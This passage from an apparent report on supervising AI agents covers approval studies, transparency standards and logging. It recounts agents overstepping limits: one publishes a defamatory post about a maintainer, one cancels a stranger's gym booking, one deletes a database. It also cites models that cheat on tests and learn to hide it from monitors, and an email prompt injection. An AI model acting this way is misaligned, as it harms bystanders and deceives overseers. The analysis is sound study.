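|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.5% | 17% |
| 2 minutes | 7.5% | 83% |
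| 18 seconds | 50% | 100% |

Even these figures overstate her chances. If the agent worked at a steady pace, about 24,000 files would already be gone when she looked halfway through the longer deletion. She would then have to understand what was happening and stop it. Yue was already watching and still needed more than three minutes. If the owner takes 30 seconds to react, she cannot interrupt the nine-second deletion however often she looks, unless she sees it coming.

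Her glances are much more useful for discovering damage afterwards. If she looked every ten minutes, she would learn of a missed nine-second deletion about five minutes after it ended, on average, provided the damage was visible. She would be far too late to stop it but would still have nearly all of a 48-hour recovery period to undo it. Occasional checks can therefore be adequate supervision when people can reverse an agent's actions, but close to useless when they can't.

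The problem grows when one person runs several agents. Researchers who study how people control robots call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate it in 2003. If a robot can work unattended for a time *N* and then needs a person's attention for a time *I*, the fan-out is

*N*/*I* + 1.

While the first robot works alone for *N* minutes, the person can attend to *N*/*I* others, where *I* is the number of minutes of attention each one needs. If each of the owner's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of her time to check what it did and tell it what to do next, she can run 20/5 + 1 = 5 of them.

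This is an upper limit. It assumes that the agents need her one at a time and that she loses no time remembering what each was doing. With five agents she also has no spare time, so if one needs ten minutes, another has to wait.

For AI agents, *N* is the harder number to measure. It is the time for which someone can leave a machine alone before its work is no longer good enough. This may be much shorter than the time before an AI agent stops and asks for something, which is tempting to use instead. By that measure, someone could have left the agent at PocketOS alone all afternoon, because it never asked for anything.

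The formula also produces a higher fan-out when the owner checks carelessly. If she spends one minute on each agent instead of five, her fan-out rises from 5 to 21. Fan-out measures how many agents she has time for, but not whether she would catch their mistakes.

### What people do when an agent asks first

Most people say they want an agent to ask before it does anything important. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning two days of work, and checking which version of an assignment to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

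The agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the students first. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. Their trust was also lowest for this task, at 3.10. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a concern, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which they define as regret that an agent acted beyond what the person would have authorised, even though it made no error. The definition doesn't quite fit their main example, because the task was to draft *and send* an email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited in case there was something to add or leave out. People seem able to authorise an email in general without meaning to authorise the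 particular one the agent writes.

They suggest that high stakes bothered the students less than an irreversible action that another person would see. Few students wanted the agent to ask before choosing the right version of a graded assignment, although that choice mattered more than the email. In that task, however, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may have come from disappointment with the result.

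People who want an agent to ask permission may not make good use of the question. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and the other seven went beyond them. Those seven included reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

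One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
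|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval, on average | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unnecessary actions approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, on average | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between them and the group that approved everything remained statistically significant, but the gap between them and the group with the AI reviewer did not. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, but the first gap was slightly larger among the randomly assigned participants.

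The participants' rules automatically allowed only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in the third group. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked, which it did often because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Before the day began, each participant had also said which actions the assistant should never take. The assistant asked to take one of these actions in 56 cases, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

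It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Those most opposed to an action could ban it with a "never" rule, so the remaining requests went to more lenient people. That would raise the approval rate, but it wouldn't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already done the screening. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show whether this was the reason.

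The 133 approvals also may not all have been mistakes. One of the seven unnecessary actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and in every group more than 80% of the people asked about it approved it. When an assistant proposes something extra and its user agrees, it has permission. Yan measured how much unrequested activity people approved, not how much they would regret. No real money or messages were involved, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

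Two of the results should still worry anyone who relies on approval. People who had to decide on every action let through two in five of the unnecessary ones. Participants in all three groups also felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they are exercising.

Fewer requests did not make people more careful either. The AI reviewer cut the requests from 18 to 10 and still showed people every action that went too far, but they blocked slightly fewer of those actions than people without the reviewer did. Eighteen actions may have been too few for fatigue to build up, and removing pointless requests might help more over months of real use.

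### Supervising less, or supervising differently?

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users approved everything automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more. An optimistic reading is that they have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, without supervising less.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A user who approves each step can object by refusing a request or by interrupting the agent. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can only interrupt. Suppose she used to refuse three actions in every hundred and interrupt once. If she now interrupts three times in every hundred, her interruptions have tripled, but her total objections have fallen from four to three. To find out whether people intervene less, researchers would have to count refusals and interruptions together, for the same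 users on similar tasks.

On the other hand, the approvals that people give up may not have been worth much. Claude Code's users had been approving nearly all requests, and Yan's participants approved much that their task didn't require. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues planned with the agent and reviewed its work. That is probably a better use of time than repeatedly clicking "yes", even though those developers took shortcuts in their reviews.

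Which actions people stop approving matters more than how many. People can check most of a coding agent's work afterwards instead of approving it in advance, because they can still inspect it and restore the old version. But when a deletion takes nine seconds and can't be undone, an interruption comes too late and a review can only establish what was lost. In that case, a request for approval may be the only chance to prevent the harm, even if the person who gets it is tired and tends to agree.

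## What happens to people who never delegated anything?

Approval requests, stop buttons and recovery periods are available only to the person who delegated the task. The repair shop's customer, whose complaint about failed brakes went into the wrong folder, has none of them. In the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the people harmed often had no interface to the agent. This matters because developers use the interface to tell people what an agent is, get their consent and correct mistakes.

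Some of these people would never suspect an agent was involved. Lovable, an AI tool that builds websites and apps, wrote an access check that let in people it should have kept out. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The people in those records had signed up for an app, and most had probably never heard of Lovable.

### Why principals check too little

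An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision behind it, as when a factory saves money by polluting a river where other people fish. Delegation can also create externalities. Suppose an agent's work is worth *b* to the person who delegates to it, and its mistakes cause an expected loss of *c* for her and *x* for strangers. She gains from delegating whenever *b* > *c*, but people as a whole gain only if *b* > *c* + *x*. When *b* is between *c* and *c* + *x*, she delegates and strangers lose more than she gains.

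The same gap affects how carefully she supervises. Suppose the shop owner could spend ten minutes a day, worth £3 to her, checking which messages her agent has filed away. On any day there is a 2% chance that the agent has filed away a complaint about a dangerous fault. Missing that complaint would cost her £20 in lost business and cost the customer £500.

| | Counting only her losses | Counting the customer's too |
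|---|---|---|
| Loss if the agent buries a complaint | £20 | £520 |
| Expected loss per day | £0.40 | £10.40 |
| Cost of checking | £3 | £3 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

This owner checks less because most of the damage falls on someone else, whereas the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model checks less because her agent is good. Having to pay the customer's £500 would give the owner a reason to check, and this is partly how agency law protects outsiders. But the customer would first have to find out what had happened.

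The principal is even less likely to bear losses that are small and spread over many people. Suppose someone spends five minutes telling an agent to propose changes to 40 free software projects, and a volunteer spends 15 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take ten hours of other people's time, but no volunteer has lost enough to pursue anyone for it. Externalities can also be good. If one of the 40 changes fixes a fault that thousands of people run into, the ten hours may have been well spent.

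Harm from an agent is harder for an outsider to trace than pollution from a pipe. The outsider sees only the agent's action, but the harm might have started with the model, the user's instructions, something in the agent's memory or a flaw in another company's website. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that begins in one part of such a system and spreads to others, as when a tampered document leads to a harmful action.

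### The maintainer and the angry post

*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is an unusually full account by someone who had delegated nothing. Its author, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. The maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept, had received so many poor submissions written with AI that they began to require a human who could show that they understood the change.

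In February 2026 Shambaugh closed a proposal from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an OpenClaw agent. The agent looked up his past work and searched the internet for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh knew that the author was an agent, which at least meant he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might want to hurt him. He didn't know who ran it, which model it used or what its instructions were. He could reply to the agent, and it apologised, but the post stayed up and the agent carried on submitting code to other projects. No company could switch it off, because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers and nobody has to register to use it. GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, could presumably have suspended the account. Shambaugh's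 only way to reach the person behind the agent was to appeal on his blog.

The operator eventually came forward, anonymously. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data, and had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me".

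Mitchell recommended sandboxes as a way to keep people in control of agents that write code. This sandbox protected the operator's files from the agent but didn't protect anyone else. The agent also gave its operator a chance to step in, but the operator turned it down to save a few minutes. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

Some of the damage was repairable. Shambaugh published his own account quickly enough for people to read both sides, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut it down. But Shambaugh acknowledges that he was unusually well prepared, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He already used coding agents, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing a reply.

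He also tried to work out how much of this the agent had done by itself. Its GitHub record shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the post appearing eight hours in. He gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are one person's estimates, and they rely partly on the word of an anonymous operator who had good reason to play down their role.

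Even if the agent did act alone, the cause is hard to identify. Its personality file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", but it also included an invitation for the agent to edit the file, and the operator couldn't say when that line had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the degree of autonomy makes little difference to people in his position. It matters more to the argument about delegation, because if the operator ordered the attack, this was ordinary harassment with a faster tool.

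Some Wikipedia editors had an experience similar to Shambaugh's. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent named Tom that wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it.

### The place on the waiting list

Andrew Bird had an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 book him places in gym classes that fill up quickly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*, which draws on an ABC News report of 10 August 2026, the agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym's website allowed. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked the agent whether it could move him up, and it cancelled the booking of the person at the top. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* adds that the agent did this while testing what it could do, and that when asked to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't.

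In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that the agent *could* cancel other members' bookings but doesn't mention that it did. The evidence that somebody lost a place therefore comes mainly from the ABC report.

A stranger lost first place in line, and Bird gained only one place, moving from fourth to third. The two people between them also moved up, presumably without knowing why. The day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, described the agent as completing the task in a way that the user neither intended nor explicitly approved (ASD, 2026). That is fair, but the request was awkward from the start because, unless someone ahead of Bird dropped out, he could move up only at another member's expense.

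The AI Incident Database lists the person who lost the place only as "Gym member removed from waitlist by Andrew Bird's AI agent". This member might have noticed that their booking was gone, but would have had no reason to suspect somebody else's assistant. The obvious people to ask were the gym's staff, who could perhaps have put them back by hand if they had understood the problem before the class took place. The agent drafted a report of the flaw for the support team once Bird told it to, which could protect other members but would not restore this one's place.

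The security firm Aikido later built an imitation booking system with the same two flaws and tested the same model on it in ten conversations. According to TechRepublic, the model exploited a flaw in nine of the ten. The original behaviour was therefore probably not a fluke, although Aikido had designed the system around the weaknesses it wanted to test.

ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class seems to qualify, and for Bird it was low-risk. ASD also advises that a person review what an agent does, particularly where it may affect other users, and this advice fits the case better. Bird concluded that he would still grant the permissions. "In return, I got power. I also got blast radius," he wrote. He thought the trade worthwhile, but he got the benefit while a stranger was exposed to the harm.

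### What bystanders to robots can see

Scholtz's bystander needed some idea of what a robot would do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, distinguishes two ways a robot's motion can provide this. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out by watching.

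Predictability and legibility can conflict. A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles that stand side by side moves most predictably in a straight line, but it reveals its target sooner if it swings wide to one side. Dragan and her colleagues were concerned with people who work alongside robots, but legibility matters even more for bystanders, who usually don't know the robot's goal.

Outsiders can see very little of what a software agent does, whereas a pedestrian who distrusts a driverless car can at least step back from the kerb and read its number plate. Shambaugh saw a proposed code change and then an essay about his character, with no sign in between that the essay was coming, and the gym member saw nothing.

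Seeing the machine does not guarantee a bystander's safety. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg never correctly predicted her path, which shows that bystanders and machines must each be able to predict what the other will do. A car can also harm a bystander far more than a booking agent can. Earlier research on robot failures may be of limited help to outsiders. Wang and colleagues note that a leading model of how people deal with such failures concerns users and relies largely on failures that researchers staged.

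### What agents change

People have never had much say in other people's decisions. A company that closes a factory seldom asks the town first, and a human contributor could have written an equally unfair post about Shambaugh. So autonomous agents didn't create this kind of exclusion, though they could make it worse.

One difference is the number of actions a single person can set in motion. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an agent access to his iMessage account. He said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says billions of agents could soon be acting for people, which would multiply the effect of every loophole they learn to exploit. Autonomy isn't the only cause, since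 Matplotlib's maintainers were already struggling with poor submissions when people still pasted in AI-written code by hand.

Speed also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. MJ Rathbun worked for 59 hours without a break, which would take a person working eight-hour days more than a week. Shambaugh spent hours on his own reply, and he thinks the agent researched and wrote its posts faster than any human could have.

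People also can't always tell who or what is acting. Wang and colleagues describe a bot built on GPT-3 that answered questions on Reddit, some about suicide, for about a week. Readers thought a person was writing the comments, and an engineer eventually identified the bot. In another case, Amazon created listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge. Shoppers had no way to tell that the retailers had never seen the listings, and some of the prices didn't match the retailers' own.

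People harmed by an agent may also have no one to contact who can put things right, and they can easily mistake an agent that replies for such a person. Anonymous abuse is much older than AI, but an anonymous person who writes an abusive post can usually take it down and may read the replies. The agent gave Shambaugh a fluent answer and an apology but left the post up, while the person who could have removed it was barely paying attention.

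A second wrong done to Shambaugh the same month shows how much it helps to have someone to contact. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and Shambaugh observes that they knew whom to be unhappy with. He still had to press the site to restore the article's text and explain the retraction properly. AI had produced false material about him in both cases, but only the second involved a known publisher with a reputation to lose.

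### Help for people who had none

Agents can also act for people who previously had nobody to act for them, giving them the kind of help that wealthier people already get from solicitors and assistants. The customer with the failed brakes may not have the time or confidence to pursue a complaint. Their own agent could write to the shop and, if nobody replied within a week, find out where to complain next.

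The old arrangements weren't necessarily fair either. Before Bird had an agent, places in popular classes went to whoever could keep refreshing the booking page, which favours people with free mornings. His agent also found a flaw that had exposed every member's bookings to anyone who knew how to exploit it. The operator of MJ Rathbun set out to improve free scientific software, which would have benefited many strangers if it had gone well.

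How much agents can help depends on what a person lacks. An agent can help someone who lacks time or expertise, as with the brake complaint, without taking anything that another person is entitled to. But when people want places in a full class, their agents mostly compete with one another. If 20 members want 12 places and all 20 have agents, eight still miss out. If only 15 have agents, the other five are probably worse off than before.

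An agent also can't refer people to a human contact if there isn't one. Shambaugh understood how these systems work and had help from a reader who knew how to extract the account's activity records, but he still doesn't know the operator's name.

Anyone who uses an agent to defend themselves also becomes a principal, with as little reason as other principals to check what their agent does to others. If the customer's agent wrote to every garage in town to ask whether they had seen the same fault, the people reading those messages would be outsiders affected by the customer's decision to delegate.

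## Transparency: who must be shown what, and when

Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him but not who was running it. The gym member had no reason to suspect an agent, and the owner of the repair shop may not know that her agent has misfiled a complaint. These people lack different information, so telling a designer to make an agent "transparent" is of little use unless the instruction specifies who should see what, and by when.

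### How transparency became a design requirement

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed three principles for designing AI systems that act without direct human control. As Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, set them out, they are roughly these:

- Accountability: the system's decisions must follow from its algorithms and data in a way that allows it to explain and justify them.
- Responsibility: a clear chain must link each decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it.
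- Transparency: people must be able to inspect how the system decides, what data it uses and where the data came from.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dignum wrote that "greater autonomy must come with greater responsibility". People can ask an employee to explain a decision, but they can find out why a system made one only if its designers kept a record or gave the system some way to answer. Dignum also pointed out that a person who is supposed to step in needs enough information at that moment, so a report the next morning is too late.

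Dignum treats accountability partly as a property of an algorithm, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Nobody can fine a program or make it pay compensation, even if it explains itself perfectly. Dignum also thought that the deep-learning systems of 2017 could not link their decisions to their inputs in a way people would understand, so the systems that most needed the three principles were the least able to satisfy them.

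Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73. They also complain that each set defines it vaguely and in its own way, which may help explain why so many organisations could agree to it.

### Four audiences

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that machines must be transparent to different groups in different ways. At least four groups need information about an AI agent. In the table, "operator" means whoever keeps the agent running, such as the company that hosts it.

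| Audience | What they need to know | When | Example from the repair shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The plan, what the agent has done, and what she can still change | Before and during the task, and for as long as she can undo it | The agent plans to archive 600 messages, and the owner can restore any of them |
| Operator | Warnings that something is wrong | While there is time to act | The agent is deleting mail 50 times faster than usual |
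| Investigator | The full record | Afterwards, though someone must have kept it from the start | Which instructions and messages the agent had read when it misfiled the complaint |
| Affected third party | That an agent acted, for whom, and how to object | When the action affects them | Software sorted the customer's complaint, and here is how to reach a person |

One document can't serve all four. The full record would give the owner too much detail and show the customer other people's mail. Timing also matters. *AudAgent* (2025), which describes a tool for checking what agents do with private data, argues that logs are insufficient if users see them only after the data has already been shared.

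### Levels that someone can test

IEEE, a professional association that publishes engineering standards, tried to make transparency something an assessor could check. Its standard 7001 defines transparency as honest information, relevant to the causes of a system's actions, in a form meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the 2021 draft, list five audiences: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level sets a requirement that a system either meets or doesn't.

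Here are two of the levels for accident investigators, as Winfield and colleagues abbreviate them for robots, with a guess at what an equivalent record would show about the complaint.

| | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot must log | Sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs, with dates and times | The same in a standard format, plus its high-level decisions and the reasons for them |
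| What investigators might learn about the complaint | At 10:14 the agent moved the message to "old correspondence" | It did so because it matched the message to a repair the shop had finished last year |

The first record would let the owner find the message, and the second would also let her stop the agent from burying the next one. Driverless cars once had a similar problem. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, their simple data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Investigators of the Tempe crash could learn much more about why it happened, because Uber's system had recorded how it classified Elaine Herzberg from moment to moment.

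Designers are supposed to choose a level according to the risk. In a worked example, Winfield and colleagues decide that a hospital's robot vacuum cleaner needs only level 3 for investigators, because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By that reasoning, an agent that works out its own methods needs at least level 4.

To comply with the standard, a system only needs to reach level 1 for a single audience. For users of a robot, that means supplying a manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and they want companies to report a level for each audience.

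Language models have also exposed a weakness in the standard that was hard to see in 2021. Level 3 for users calls for a function that answers "why did you just do that?", which most robots could not do then. Almost any AI agent can now produce a fluent answer, but it is much harder to test whether the answer is true, and the standard's definition requires it to be honest.

### What logs record and leave out

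An action log records, in order, what an agent received, did and got back. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of such logs and found that logging methods commonly capture inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer capture the agent's reasoning or its permissions. At PocketOS, an ordinary log would have contained the command that deleted the database. A log of permissions would also have shown that a token meant for managing web domains could delete storage, and someone might have noticed that before the agent used it.

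Developers can record an agent's activity from inside its software or at the boundary where it connects to other services. Logging from inside captures more about what the agent was trying to do, but misses activity in software that isn't set up for logging. Logging at the boundary makes it easier to catch every outgoing request, but harder to tell which task led to it. Wang, Sun and colleagues found few methods that combine the two. They also found that records often stop when one agent hands work to another, which is a serious gap if a user's agent has passed part of her task to five others.

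*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses an exploit called EchoLeak to show why investigators need a full record. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Public reports described what happened, but not whether Copilot had wrongly treated the instructions as its user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults need different fixes. To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

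They would also need someone to have kept these records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a driver's brakes failed six weeks after an agent misfiled a complaint, the record might already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can spend money, even if nobody has reported a problem.

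### Agent identifiers

A log helps outsiders only if they can trace what happened back to a particular agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier linked to its principal. The model's name wouldn't be enough, since thousands of copies may be working for different people.

An identifier needn't reveal the principal's name to everyone. A number plate lets a pedestrian report a car without learning who owns it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents should similarly show, by default, that somebody has authorised them without showing who. If MJ Rathbun had carried such an identifier, whoever held the register could have contacted the operator on Shambaugh's behalf. But the operator ran open-source software on their own machine and had no reason to register voluntarily,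 so websites or the law would have had to require it.

CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that U.S. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents. A separate bill would make AI-powered "stealth" web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026).

Websites often treat agents worse when they identify themselves. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the name the visiting software gave. When it called itself ChatGPT-User, 21% of sites refused it and 5% sent a different page from the one an ordinary browser received. Only 0.5% refused it when it called itself Firefox. An agent could therefore avoid most refusals by posing as a person's browser.

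Proof of identity removes much of this penalty. Sites can recognise Anthropic's real page-fetching service by its published internet addresses. In a smaller test, the service could fetch 77% of the pages that had been refused to an imitation using the same name. But only seven of the 30 agents examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had stable, published names and addresses that a website could check, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

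Even a good system of identifiers would miss agents that work inside their user's own browser. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that these agents may look exactly like the customer. He recommends that the organisation send a receipt to the person in whose name the agent acted, so that they can see and challenge what it did. A gym could notify members whenever their booking changes, whether or not their own agent made the change. The member whose place Bird's agent cancelled would then have known in time to complain before the class.

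### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission's guidelines include AI agents among their examples.

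The duty has a gap for bystanders. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that it applies only when the system communicates with a person directly. If the shop's agent answers the customer's complaint, the customer should learn that software wrote the reply. If the agent files the complaint away without replying, the duty probably doesn't apply, even though silence harms the customer more. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets transparency more broadly, extending it to everyone whose rights or interests an agent's actions affect. The paper concedes that a company whose agents use many tools would find it hard to identify all those people.

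Developers could also train models to say they are AI whenever someone asks, as *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes. Because the behavior would be part of the model, it should persist in any product a company builds around it. This would have helped the Reddit users who mistook a bot's comments for a person's, if one of them had asked. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 21 of its 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that makers of business products generally left disclosure to their customers.

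### How far to trust an agent's account of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal a lot. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which one of OpenAI's models planned in its written reasoning to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also learned from the agents' reasoning that some had recognised they might be exceeding their scope.

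But Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the written reasoning isn't always the reasoning that produced the action. Training can also make it less informative. Baker and colleagues found that when developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

A plan to cheat in an agent's reasoning is good evidence that it cheated, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its runs, its reasoning reveals this in 60% of those, and honest runs never look suspicious. If the reasoning in a run looks clean, the chance that the agent cheated falls from 10% to about 4%. If training has taught the model to hide its plans, so that its reasoning reveals only 10% of the cheating, the chance falls only to about 9%, and someone who reads the clean reasoning may well feel reassured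 despite having learned almost nothing.

An explanation that an agent writes afterwards, such as the "confession" at PocketOS, deserves even less weight. The 2023 and 2025 studies tested older models, and the rates will differ for current ones. Whatever the rate, investigators should check an agent's account against what it did.

### What people at home wanted to know

Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, asked what kind of account people want from systems that run a home. They held two workshops with 32 people, 20 of them university staff and 12 visitors to a technology festival. Participants saw scenarios about a man, Donald, whose house acts for him. In the pleasant version it keeps his fridge full, and in the unpleasant one it opens his windows for no apparent reason and sends his car away for recycling.

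The participants wanted to know whose interests the house was serving. One asked, "who is it that's telling you that you need to change your car?" Another imagined a house ordering a spare part for the washing machine that suited the manufacturer better than the owner. Riedl and Desai have the same worry about the agent that buys the more expensive phonograph. A list of the agent's actions wouldn't resolve it, because the purchase itself looks normal.

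They didn't ask for technical detail. When one pointed out that most people live with a gas boiler they don't understand, another replied that people do understand the thermostat, because it is simple. But Nilsson and colleagues conclude that people want to be given the motive and the reason as part of the action, or before it in a case like the car. An explanation after the car has gone is too late. Understanding the reason for an action also didn't make it acceptable. If a house opens a window because the room is hot, its owner may still object because nobody is home.

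Nobody in this study lived in such a house. The participants reacted to deliberately exaggerated stories, and many worked in technology or research. Designers can draw good questions from their answers, but the answers don't show how many householders would read an explanation every time the heating came on.

### What companies can't see

Large organisations may not even know what agents they have. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Employees with no technical training can now build agents, and some companies have thousands. Nearly all the specialists wanted an inventory first, showing each agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is still active. They also wanted a card for each agent listing its abilities and permissions, and a map of which agents depend on which.

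One healthcare specialist gave an example of why an agent's card should list its permissions. An employee who is allowed to see patients' records builds an agent that runs with that employee's access. A colleague who isn't allowed to see the records can then get them through the agent. A log of the agent's reasoning wouldn't reveal this problem, because the agent is doing its job.

In the survey, 76% of executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80% gave the same rating to safeguards that automatically block forbidden actions. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their paper ends with a prototype of the card. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but a survey of executives' opinions can't show whether these tools prevent harm or whether companies use them.

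### Patients who don't know that software diagnosed them

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines medical systems in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana whose results can take effect without a clinician reviewing them. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Hospitals and screening programmes use it because radiologists are scarce, so it often works where nobody is qualified to check it. In an early trial, it rated a random patient with tuberculosis as more likely to have the disease than a random patient without it 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

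According to Brown and Yamoah, patients don't learn that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. If the software misses a case, the patient goes home untreated and may infect others. In Ghana, people describe their symptoms to chatbots on their phones, and some rely mainly on the reply to decide whether to see a doctor.

Brown and Yamoah distinguish a technical failure, in which even the developers may be unable to explain a result, from a failure of communication, in which nobody tells the patient. The communication failure is far easier to fix, and better research on explaining AI would not help with it.

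They relied on published reports and interviewed no patients. For Zambia, part of their evidence is that studies of the software's accuracy don't mention telling patients, but nurses may have told them anyway. They also want patients to be able to demand human review. That is harder to provide where the alternative to software may be no screening, but the difficulty doesn't justify hiding the software's role from patients.

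### Misplaced trust, surveillance and unread logs

Some critics think transparency can make matters worse. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge a study in which tools for explaining a model led people to trust it too much. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. People may assume an explanation is accurate because it is clear.

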